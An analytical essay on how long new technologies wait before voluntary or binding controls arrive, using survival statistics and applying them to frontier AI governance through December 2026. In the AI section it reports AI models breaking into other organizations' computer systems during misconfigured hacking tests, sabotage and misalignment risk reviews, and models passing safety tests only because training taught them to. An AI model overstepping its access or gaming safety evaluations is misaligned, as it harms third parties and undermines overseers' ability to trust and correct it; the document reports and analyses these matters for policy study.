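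The time from first rule to majority coverage depends on who made the first rule. When a national legislature or regulator made it, it usually covered most of the relevant firms or people at once. Breach laws spread state by state and took another three years to reach a majority. Car controls may have taken far longer, but the 67 years is only an upper limit because it counts up to the federal act of 1966.

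There is no clear sign that institutions have become faster or slower. The three binding rules on technologies from before 1950 took 2, 13 and 31 years, a median of 13. The six later ones have a median of 12.5. But a technology that appeared in 2006 can't yet have a lag of more than about 20 years, so the recent lags are biased downwards.

### Controls that had not arrived

The 13-year median for binding rules leaves out gene splicing and supplier security, which had no such rule when observation ended. That discards information, because a case that has gone 60 years without a rule is evidence that some waits are long. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive at the end of a study. Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the usual solution in 1958, and *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data* (D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues, 2021) explains it with worked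 examples.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate, S(t), is the estimated share of cases still waiting for a control t years after the start event:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over the times at which controls arrived, up to t

At each of those times, d is the number of controls that arrived and n is the number of cases that still had no control just before. A censored case counts in n until observation of it ends, and it never counts in d.

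For the eleven cases in the binding-rule column, the calculation goes as follows.

| Years since start | Still waiting, n | Arrivals, d | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 1 | 10/11 | 0.91 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 0.81 |
| 11 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.61 |
| 13 | 6 | 2 | 4/6 | 0.40 |
| 19 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.30 |
| 31 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.20 |
| 39 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.10 |

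Between the first two rows, n falls by two because the car rule arrived after two years and gene splicing dropped out after five, when the last bill in Congress had failed. The estimate never reaches zero because the supplier security case was still unresolved after the last arrival.

The median, the time at which S(t) first falls to one half or below, is 13 years with or without the two censored cases. But dropping those cases shortens the time for three-quarters of the controls to arrive from 31 years to 19, and makes it look as if every control eventually arrives.

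Changing the status of a single case can also raise or lower the median. If a one-off reporting duty is too weak to count as control of nanotechnology, that case had been waiting for at least 15 years as of 2021, and the median would be 19 years. Dropping all three waiting cases would bring it back down to 13.

These estimates are rough. Greenwood's formula, the standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a Kaplan–Meier estimate, gives a standard error of about 16 percentage points for the 40 per cent still waiting after 13 years. An approximate 95 per cent interval therefore runs from 10 to 71 per cent.

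The method also assumes, as D'Arrigo and colleagues explain, that a case that drops out is as likely to have the event later as the cases that remain. Gene splicing probably breaks this assumption. Congress stopped considering bills partly because the feared epidemic never came, so a statute had become less likely. If we assume that a statute would never have passed and keep the case in n throughout, the median stays at 13 years, but the share of cases still without the event after 39 years rises from 10 to 18 per cent.

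### Predicting the next lag

A simpler rule gives a range for the next case's lag without assuming the shape of the distribution. It requires the cases to be exchangeable, which means that someone who knew the lags but not which technology each belonged to would have no reason to expect any particular technology to have the longest one.

Suppose there are n observed lags and one more to come. Each of the n + 1 lags is equally likely to be the longest, so the new one has a 1/(n + 1) chance of exceeding all the others. It has the same chance of being the shortest. The chance that it falls inside the observed range is what is left:

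1 − 2/(n + 1) = (n − 1)/(n + 1)

Based on the nine observed lags for binding rules, the next binding rule has an 80 per cent probability of arriving between 2 and 39 years after the start event, the shortest and longest lags. By the same reasoning, it has a 60 per cent probability of arriving between 9 and 31 years after the start event, the second-shortest and second-longest lags. For voluntary standards, which have only five observed lags, the probability of falling between the shortest and longest, 3 and 36 years, is 67 per cent.

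The 80 per cent figure excludes both waiting cases. Supplier security has already waited longer than 39 years, so its lag will exceed all the observed ones. Including it makes ten cases and lowers the probability for the same range to 8/11, or 73 per cent. Gene splicing can't be ranked, because it has waited only five years, which is shorter than most of the observed lags. If the next lag falls outside the range, we can't use the rule to estimate how far outside it will be.

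A range of 2 to 39 years is too wide to help much with planning, but it is a reason to doubt confident forecasts that use precedent alone to give a date to within a year or two.

### Cases chosen because a control came

Most of the cases are in the table because there was a law or standard to write about. Only two of the eleven (18 per cent) had no binding rule, whereas 40 per cent of the curriculum teams in Kahneman's story never finished. The two shares need not match, but the comparison suggests how easily someone working from memory could overlook the failures.

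Adding two technologies that went more than 40 years without a rule would raise the median from 13 to 19 years, and adding four would raise it to 31. Four such technologies would not be hard to find, but some, such as the electric can opener, never needed a rule. A fair comparison should include only risks that people seriously proposed to control.

Official statistics have the same gap. The 93-month average for the 58 workplace safety standards in GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) leaves out any that OSHA had not finished. Officials told GAO that they had been working on a silica standard since 1997, a beryllium standard since 2000 and one on walking surfaces since 2003. If those three had been finished on the day GAO reported, the average would have been about 95 months. That is a small change, but GAO gave the three as examples, and there may have been other unfinished standards.

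The remedy is to use a list made before anyone knew the outcomes. For example, a researcher could take every technological risk that congressional committees discussed in 1975 and follow each one to the present. Nobody seems to have done this for the kinds of control in the table.

### Cases that share a history

Supplier questionnaires, SOC 2 and cloud security are largely the same case. All three arose because companies were putting records on other companies' computers, and the Cloud Security Alliance contributed to each by writing a questionnaire, endorsing SOC 2 and publishing the first cloud guidance. The table already combines questionnaires and SOC 2, and cloud security should arguably be included with them. The breach and data protection rows are also related, since all four rows concern records kept on computers.

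Counting related cases separately makes a forecast look more certain than it is. If the four rows about computer records count as one case, the nine observed lags become seven, and the probability that the next lag falls inside the range drops from 80 to 75 per cent. Entering every state's breach law separately would be much worse. With fifty lags the rule would give 49/51, or 96 per cent, but that figure would be based on American states copying a breach law, so it would be almost no use for predicting lags in other technologies.

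Exchangeable cases don't have to be fully independent, but the four rows on computer records resemble one another more than any of them is likely to resemble the next technology. Removing all four leaves seven cases, including gene splicing. The median lag is still 13 years, but the maximum falls below 39.

### Start dates chosen in hindsight

Counting from the first widely reported harm instead of from first use changes the results more than anything else. Six of the cases have both dates.

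| Risk category | From first use or nearest event | Reported harm | From that harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | 19 years | Outage, October 2025 | −0.8 years |
| High-speed trading | 12 years | Flash crash, May 2010 | 0.1 years |
| Stolen records | 39 years | Payroll break-in, May 2002 | 1.1 years |
| Air crashes | 13 years | Navy airship, September 1925 | 1.3 years |
| Car collisions | 2 years | First pedestrian death, 1899 | 2 years |
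| Steamboat boilers | 31 years | First deadly explosion, 1816 | 22 years |

The median delay is 16 years from first use, but only 1.2 years from the harm. The shorter median is weak evidence that institutions respond within about a year once something goes badly wrong, since historians remember the airship crash and the payroll break-in largely because laws followed them. The delay also depends on which event starts the count. For stolen records, counting from October 1998, when Congress made identity theft a crime, gives 4.7 years. The 22 years for steamboats would shrink to less than three months if the count began with the *Moselle* explosion in April 1838.

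A forecaster in 1830 could not have known which explosion would soon be followed by a law. To avoid relying on hindsight, researchers should set a threshold beforehand, such as the first accident to kill ten people or the first theft of 100,000 records, and apply it to every case, whether or not a law followed. First commercial use leaves researchers less room to choose, but still some, as the blue boxes show.

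### Controls that replaced older ones

Dating European data protection from the GDPR would raise the lag in that row from 9 years to 54. That change alone would increase the median for binding rules from 13 to 19 years, and the mean of the observed lags from about 17 to about 22.

Old rules can also cover a technology before it exists. British cars in the late nineteenth century fell under laws written for steam engines. According to Deloitte, an 1861 act limited these vehicles to 10 miles an hour, and an 1865 act required someone to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament repealed the requirements in 1896. A British row for cars would therefore have a negative lag, and its first control would end three years before the American row begins.

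First controls and stronger controls need separate tables. The time from an early control to a more demanding one was about 3 years for trading halts, 8.5 years for California's breach law (counting to the duty to notify the attorney general), 14 years for steamboat boilers, and almost 20 years for European data protection (from the 1998 deadline for national laws under the Directive to the GDPR). The median of these four is about 11 years. They have the same selection bias, because they leave out early controls that nobody strengthened.

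### Which cases belong together

Every calculation so far has treated steamboats, share trading and databases as members of the same class. Philosophers call the difficulty of justifying such a choice the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek explains that an event can belong to several classes, and its probability can change depending on which one we use. He argues that this problem, usually seen as a defect of the view that probabilities are frequencies, also arises in some form for most other accounts of probability, including the view that they are degrees of belief. A forecaster therefore can't avoid the problem by calling the base rate a personal judgement.

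A forecaster with many predictions to check could divide past cases into groups and test whether the predictions were right on average in each. But *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* explains that no finite amount of data can verify this for every possible way of dividing the cases. Eleven cases are too few for a serious test, even if they are divided into only two or three groups.

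A forecaster can do no better than try several reasonable reference classes and see how much the answer changes. One alternative keeps only the risks that involve computers. Another counts a rule only if it covered all of the United States or all of the EU. In that class, the lag is 67 years for cars and 34 for European data protection, and the United States still has no general federal law on stolen records after at least 59 years.

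| Reference class | Cases | Without a rule when observation ended | Kaplan–Meier median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All binding rules | 11 | 2 | 13 years |
| Computer-related risks only | 6 | 1 | 13 years |
| Rules covering the whole US or EU | 11 | 3 | 19 years |

In the last two classes, S(t) falls to exactly one half at the median and stays there until the next arrival, so the medians could just as accurately be given as "13 to 19" and "19 to 31". The kind of technology seems to matter less than how much of a continent the rule has to cover. This makes sense because a single state can act without waiting for the others.

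A forecaster who knows that a regulator already has legal authority could instead use a class of rules that agencies wrote under existing powers. GAO's 93 months is the average for one such class, 58 standards from the workplace safety agency, counted from when the agency publicly began work on each. Standards finished in the 1980s took 70 months on average, compared with 118 months for those finished in the 1990s. The nine with deadlines set by Congress or a court took 55 months on average, though Congress had also excused at least three of them from some of the usual procedures.

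The time needed also depends on which agency writes the rule. EHS Today's *GAO Chief*, a trade press report on a Senate hearing about the study, notes that the workplace safety agency took 50 per cent longer than the Environmental Protection Agency to set a standard. The workplace safety agency's average of nearly eight years therefore corresponds to a little over five at the Environmental Protection Agency. A forecaster who doesn't yet know which agency will write a rule, or whether Congress will set a deadline, can't tell which average applies.

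*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) says that choosing a reference class "involves both art and science". It also warns that the outside view can miss unprecedented outcomes because it relies on past cases. Flyvbjerg thinks the outside view will still be more accurate than the inside view for most projects. But his evidence comes from planners who are too optimistic about their own work, and it is less clear which way people err when they guess how soon a legislature will act.

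### The claim that policy takes five to twenty years

Writers on the pacing problem often want a single figure, and one in circulation is that policy cycles take five to twenty years. Deloitte's *The future of regulation* (2018) contrasts this figure with the growth of companies such as Airbnb, which went from 21,000 guest arrivals in 2009 to 80 million in 2016.

Deloitte gives no source for the figure, although its report has extensive endnotes. The nearest ones support statements about how quickly innovations spread and how fast Airbnb grew. Deloitte originally wrote that the cycle "often" takes this long. Its Belgian legal practice repeated the figure in French, in *L'avenir de la réglementation*, but dropped the "often".

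Deloitte also doesn't define when a policy cycle starts or ends. If a cycle runs from a formal proposal to a rule in force, the figure is too high for many laws. The typical state breach law took nine months from filing to taking effect, and even the GDPR took just over six years from proposal to application. The workplace standards GAO reviewed fit the figure better, taking from 15 months to 19 years.

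The figure of five to twenty years fairly describes the middle of the distribution if the cycle runs from first use to first binding rule. Six of the nine observed lags fall within that range. But cars took 2 years, steamboats 31 and stolen records 39, and supplier security still has no binding rule after more than 60. A forecaster who treated the range as a firm limit would therefore have been wrong in four of the ten cases that can be placed inside or outside it.

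## Controls on frontier AI up to December 2026

Frontier AI came under controls sooner than most older technologies did. The first voluntary standard came less than three years after the first commercial model, and the first lasting binding duties came about five years after it. The controls are weaker than these dates suggest, because most of them let a developer write the standard it must meet.

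### Three start dates

On 11 June 2020, the AI company OpenAI began giving outside customers access to GPT-3, a program that writes text. That release is the closest match to first commercial use, although it had a waiting list and most of the customers were software developers. The general public mostly encountered the technology through ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Counting from ChatGPT's release shortens every lag by about two and a half years. The GPT-3 date is better for comparisons with steamboats or databases, because those cases also start from early use rather than from when the public took notice.

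The date of the first widely reported serious harm depends on which kind of harm is meant. Criminals have used AI for fraud for years, but fraud was already illegal. The new laws on frontier models are mostly about catastrophes, including a model acting outside its developer's control. For that risk, 30 July 2026 is a defensible date, because Anthropic disclosed that day that its Claude models had got into other organizations' computer systems without permission three times.

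Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the intrusions took place during tests of the models' hacking ability. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had set up the tests wrongly and the models were on the open internet. OpenAI reported a similar problem, and a forecaster who started from its report instead would get slightly different figures. Neither company seems to have reported any injuries, so whether the harm was serious is arguable, but it was widely reported.

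One of the intrusions also went unrecognized for about seven months, even by Anthropic, which held the records. Liu calls this kind of delay observational lag. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and missed this fourth intrusion, which dated from January 2026. It found the intrusion in August while preparing transcripts for outside reviewers, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

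The table gives the lag in years to each control on companies that build frontier models. A negative number means the control came first.

| Control | Date | From GPT-3 | From ChatGPT | From the reported intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI risk framework | January 2023 | 2.6 | 0.2 | −3.5 |
| First White House commitments | July 2023 | 3.1 | 0.6 | −3.0 |
| First company safety framework | September 2023 | 3.3 | 0.8 | −2.9 |
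| Federal order to share safety tests (revoked January 2025) | October 2023 | 3.4 | 0.9 | −2.7 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | December 2023 | 3.5 | 1.0 | −2.6 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | 5.1 | 2.7 | −1.0 |
| Published outside review of a risk report | October 2025 | 5.4 | 2.9 | −0.8 |
| California's SB 53 in force | January 2026 | 5.6 | 3.1 | −0.6 |
| Export controls on Anthropic's models | June 2026 | 6.0 | 3.5 | −0.1 |
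| EU power to fine model developers | August 2026 | 6.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| White House accord | September 2026 | 6.3 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Accord deadline for hiring auditors | 31 December 2026 | 6.6 | 4.1 | 0.4 |
| New York's RAISE Act in force | 1 January 2027 | 6.6 | 4.1 | 0.4 |
| Accord deadline for minimum standards | 31 January 2027 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| Illinois audits begin | 2028 | 7.6 | 5.1 | 1.4 |

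The table leaves out China, whose rules on generative AI services took effect in August 2023, because the older cases are American and European.

### Voluntary commitments

NIST, the American standards agency, published its general framework for managing AI risks eight weeks after ChatGPT appeared. NIST had been drafting it for well over a year, so it can't have been a response to ChatGPT. The framework covers AI of every kind. The first standards aimed at the most capable models came later, from the AI companies themselves.

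In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary, unenforceable commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release and to protect the models from theft. Eight more companies joined them in September, as The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* reports.

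Anthropic published the first company safety framework later that September. Such a framework describes dangerous abilities that a future model might have, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will add if a model gets close to them. The idea spread quickly. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, but that most measures for managing AI risk were still voluntary. A company can also rewrite its framework at any time unless a law restricts this.

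ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organization, came out in December 2023. A company that adopts it sets up procedures for identifying and handling risks, and can pay a certifier to check them. The standard applies to companies that use AI as well as those that build it. It governs how a company makes decisions and sets no limit on a model's capabilities.

Three years later, the White House negotiated another voluntary agreement, a one-page accord that President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. They signed it 61 days after Anthropic disclosed the intrusions and five weeks before the midterm elections. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) links the accord to public alarm about the hacking and cites a poll in which 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI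 companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The signatories promised to work with independent auditors and to try to stop their models from getting into other systems "in unintended ways".

The accord gave no dates. The companies agreed them with the administration's AI task force on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
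|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. As Stan points out, no deadline says when the auditors must finish their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not started work. The last commitment is even weaker, because the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that the companies "will aim to" hold the board meeting.

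Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formalizing self-regulation and notes that it refers vaguely to possible future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start". The accord goes further than the 2023 commitments, which included outside testing but no continuing auditor, board committee or dates. If all six companies have auditors by January, that will be fast for a voluntary control, although the companies will choose and pay their own auditors, as suppliers do for SOC 2.

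### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT, mainly to regulate particular uses of AI such as software that screens job applicants. It contained no duties for general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council added these during the negotiations, which ChatGPT had made far more prominent. As with the GDPR, the event that caught the public's attention came when a bill was already in progress, and it affected the law's content more than its timing.

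The EU signed the AI Act in June 2024, 38 months after the proposal, compared with 51 months for the GDPR. Since 2 August 2025, every developer of a general-purpose model has had to document it and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

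For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these duties. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A forecaster could therefore date the control to August 2025, 2026 or 2027.

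Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a code of practice published in July 2025. The code is more detailed than any of the American laws, but each developer must still decide what level of risk is acceptable and justify that decision. Meta refused to sign the code, which is legal because developers may show compliance in other ways.

The EU has postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses. Liu gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, so the delays are 16 and 12 months. These rules mostly concern companies that sell or use AI for a particular purpose, not companies that build frontier models. The EU is therefore regulating developers of the largest models sooner than developers of recruitment software,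 even though it set out in 2021 to regulate recruitment software.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's first attempt to control frontier AI failed when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. State senator Scott Wiener had introduced the bill that February. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for recommendations. Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, to include many of them, as he announced on 9 July 2025 in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed SB 53 82 days later, on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

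| Count from | To signature | To effect |
|---|---|---|
| First bill, February 2024 | 20 months | 23 months |
| SB 53 rewritten, July 2025 | 2.7 months | 5.8 months |

The second row resembles the typical state breach law, which took four months to sign and nine to take effect. The first row more fairly measures how long California took to decide, for the same reason that Senator Simitian's three vetoed bills belong in the history of breach notices.

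SB 53 applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Relative to that valuation, the maximum penalty for one violation would be about as small as France's €150,000 fine was for Google in 2014, though the publicity might matter more.

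Lobbying narrowed this law, as it had narrowed the state's breach law. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the law lost safety and liability provisions after pressure from the technology industry. Late amendments also reduced the number of employees protected for reporting dangers, according to Winshell (2025) in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

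New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws with California's. All three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, much less time than California allows, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will also require large developers to undergo an annual independent audit, a requirement that the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first in any state.

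New York and Illinois copied California's frontier AI law within ten months of its signing. Data breach laws spread more slowly at first, since no other state had one in force until 2005, more than two years after California enacted its own. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists a December 2025 executive order meant to protect AI companies from varying state laws. But a president can't repeal a state statute by order, and New York and Illinois both signed their laws after the order was issued.

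### The first test of SB 53

SB 53 had been in force for months when the companies reported that their models had hacked into other organizations. This is nominally a negative lag, because the legislature acted on a warning before the harm occurred. However, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the OpenAI case and that Wiener considers this a mistake. The likely reason is that the law's definition of a critical incident includes a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and an intrusion into a company's database causes neither.

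A law's effective date is therefore a poor stop event unless the law covers the harm in question. In December 2026, California still had no specific duty to report unauthorized access by an AI model, so its lag for that harm had not ended. Ordinary computer intrusion laws concern intentional acts, and it is unclear how they apply when a developer wrongly believes that its model is offline.

In 2026, the public learned about the intrusions because the companies voluntarily disclosed them. A company can stop making such disclosures when they become embarrassing, whereas the law required ChoicePoint to send its letters in 2005.

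The response was nonetheless quick. By 22 August OpenAI was asking California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Companies rarely ask for stricter versions of laws they already have to obey. OpenAI may have been sincere, and it may also have preferred one amended law to several new ones. On 18 November, the state announced next steps towards compulsory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). This announcement came less than four months after Anthropic's disclosure, but it did not itself end the lag.

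### Federal powers

The United States had a binding federal control on frontier developers and then removed it. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require companies to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later, on his first day back in office (CGTN, 2026). None of the older cases in the base rate includes a repeal like this. Frontier AI reached the stop event 3.4 years after GPT-3 if that event is the first binding rule, or 5.1 years after, when the EU's duties began to apply, if the rule also has to survive.

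In early June 2026, the Trump administration issued an order on advanced AI. According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 article in the legal publication Lawfare, the order proposed a voluntary system in which the government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. It expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

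On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, 19 days later. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare article argues that these steps amount to a licensing system in practice.

This is the strongest control any government has used on a frontier model, since it took a product off the market. The department acted quickly because it already had the power to do so, as the Securities and Exchange Commission did after the flash crash. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority similarly used the GDPR to block ChatGPT, four months after its release. That block lasted about four weeks.

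The use of existing powers is mixed evidence of control over frontier AI. Congress designed export controls to keep technology from foreign rivals, and they contain no test of whether a model is safe. A developer can't work out from the rules in advance what it must do to comply. The withdrawal shows that the US government can act within days when it wants to, but it is weak evidence that the government will act the next time.

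### Controls on companies that use AI

Most organizations will never build a frontier model, but many now buy software that contains one. Their customers have begun asking about these models with the same tools they use to ask about data security.

| Control | Date | From GPT-3 | From ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI questions in HECVAT, for universities | early 2025 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| AI version of the CAIQ questionnaire | July 2025 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
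| AIUC-1 standard for AI agents | July 2025 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| Standard insurance exclusions for generative AI | January 2026 | 5.6 | 3.1 |
| EU rules on high-risk uses, such as recruitment | December 2027 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| EU rules on AI in regulated products | August 2028 | 8.1 | 5.7 |

The Cloud Security Alliance based its new questionnaire on a catalogue of 243 safeguards for AI systems. Buyers' questionnaires are the weakest kind of control, yet they came after the first White House commitments and the first company frameworks. This is partly because buyers did not need a special form to ask a supplier whether it would train a model on their data, and many surely asked long before 2025.

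SOC 2 has changed less. Its five sets of criteria date from 2017, and an accountant can apply them to an AI company as to any other supplier. OpenAI and Anthropic both have SOC 2 reports. These cover whether the company protects its customers' data, but not whether its model might break into someone else's system. A buyer who treats a SOC 2 report as evidence that the model is safe is relying on it for something it doesn't cover, as buyers did with SAS 70.

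AIUC-1 is an attempt to fill that gap for AI agents, meaning programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Its developer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, wants to combine a standard, an audit and an insurance policy. An insurer that pays when a certified agent causes damage has a reason to make the audit strict, much as the fire insurers did in 1894. But one start-up's standard is still far from covering most suppliers.

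Other insurers have moved away from covering AI. Since January 2026, insurers in the United States have had standard wording they can use to exclude harm caused by generative AI from a company's general liability policy. An exclusion can make the company more careful, because it will have to pay for any such harm itself. But it also removes the insurer's reason to find out what makes AI dangerous, and insurers helped control electrical fires by learning what caused them.

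### Coverage and penalties

The five stop events can now be filled in for companies that build frontier models, leaving out the revoked American order.

| Stop event | What counts | From GPT-3 | From ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| First voluntary standard | NIST framework, January 2023 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| First binding rule enacted | EU AI Act, June 2024 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Rule in force | EU duties, August 2025 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
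| Majority coverage | EU duties, August 2025 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| First penalty | None known by early December 2026 | 6.5+ | 4.0+ |

Measured coverage depends on whether one counts developers or American states. Most frontier developers came under binding duties almost at once, because nearly all of these few companies sell in the EU and the American ones also do business in California. But only three of the fifty states have a law imposing such duties.

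Coverage across countries is also low. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of frontier AI, using public information up to the end of August. Most had set up institutions of some kind, but fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The sample was not meant to represent the world, and some countries may have unpublished arrangements, but the gap is probably too large for better data to close.

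No authority seems to have fined a developer under SB 53 or the EU's duties for general-purpose models. It is too early to conclude that enforcement is weak. By December 2026, the Commission had been able to fine model developers for only four months, and SB 53 had been in force for eleven months. The first large GDPR fine came eight months after that law began to apply. Outsiders can't count the incidents that companies have reported to California, because the law keeps the reports confidential and the state's first annual summary is not due until 2027.

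### Who sets the standard and who checks it

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Legislators risk acting too early or waiting too long, so the law leaves developers, who have most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence for them. Public bodies are then supposed to check what the developers say. Ziosi hopes this evidence will lead to better rules later, and says California still needs to build up its ability to evaluate models.

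This is a sensible response to ignorance, but it means that a developer breaks the law mainly by departing from its own framework, so a developer that promises little has few ways to break it. The Illinois audits could have the same limitation, as SAS 70 did, if auditors measure each developer against its own framework.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the company's models might act against its wishes. It concluded that the risk of such actions contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic released the report in October 2025 with an outside review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, though no law required the report or the review.

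METR reviewed a later Anthropic risk report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that there was probably a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developers did not intend. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

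The reviewers' verdict is more critical than most SOC 2 customers see, and Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing it. But the terms of the review were weak. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. It removed nothing, and the reviewers say their conclusions did not change. They were mostly judging Anthropic's description of its controls, without the testing of some controls that a SOC 2 audit includes.

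METR got more access for its next assessment, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that there were redactions. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, just as a cloud provider's customers have to trust its auditor.

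The same work led METR to disagree with Anthropic over one of the company's own limits. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. An outside reviewer who can publicly disagree is almost the only check on a company that both sets a threshold and decides whether it has crossed it.

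Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that auditing can do much yet. Auditors need specific claims to verify, but AI companies do not make standardized claims about the risk of losing control of their models, and there is no settled way to measure that risk. A model may score well on a safety test simply because its training taught it to do well on the test. Cotra wants companies to publish more of their evidence first, so that other researchers can argue about it and standards can develop.

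Steamboat history supports Cotra's worry, since boiler inspections had no detectable effect until the 1852 act, which specified a pressure test. Six AI companies are supposed to have auditors and minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027, but nobody has yet agreed on a comparable test for AI.

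## What the base rate implies for frontier AI

By early December 2026, several controls on frontier AI were not in place, or at least nobody could show that they were. The table defines five of these controls fairly strictly so that people can later agree on whether a forecast about them came true.

| Control | Counts as arrived when | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory audits | A law in force requires at least one frontier developer to have an outside body audit its safety practices | Auditors that companies hire under the White House accord |
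| First penalty | A court or authority orders a developer to pay for breaking a law written for frontier or general-purpose models | Penalties under older laws, such as privacy or consumer law |
| US federal statute | Congress enacts safety duties, with penalties, for developers of the most capable models | A statute that only overrides state laws or sets up a voluntary scheme |
| Buyers' AI questions | A published survey finds that most organizations with over 1,000 employees ask suppliers standard questions about AI | The existence of questionnaires |
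| International agreement | A treaty that restricts or inspects frontier AI development is in force, with the United States and China as parties | Declarations, and treaties that either country has not joined |

### Two worked calculations

Frontier AI has already waited several years, so we should compare it only with cases that waited at least as long. Using S(t), the Kaplan–Meier share of cases still waiting after t years:

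P(arrival within s more years) = 1 − S(t + s)/S(t)

For compulsory audits, the reference class is the eleven cases in the binding-rule column. In early December 2026, 6.5 years had passed since GPT-3's release and 4.0 since ChatGPT's, and S(t) is 0.91 for both. S(t) falls to 0.40 thirteen years after GPT-3, in mid-2033, so the chance of compulsory audits by then is 1 − 0.40/0.91, or 56 per cent.

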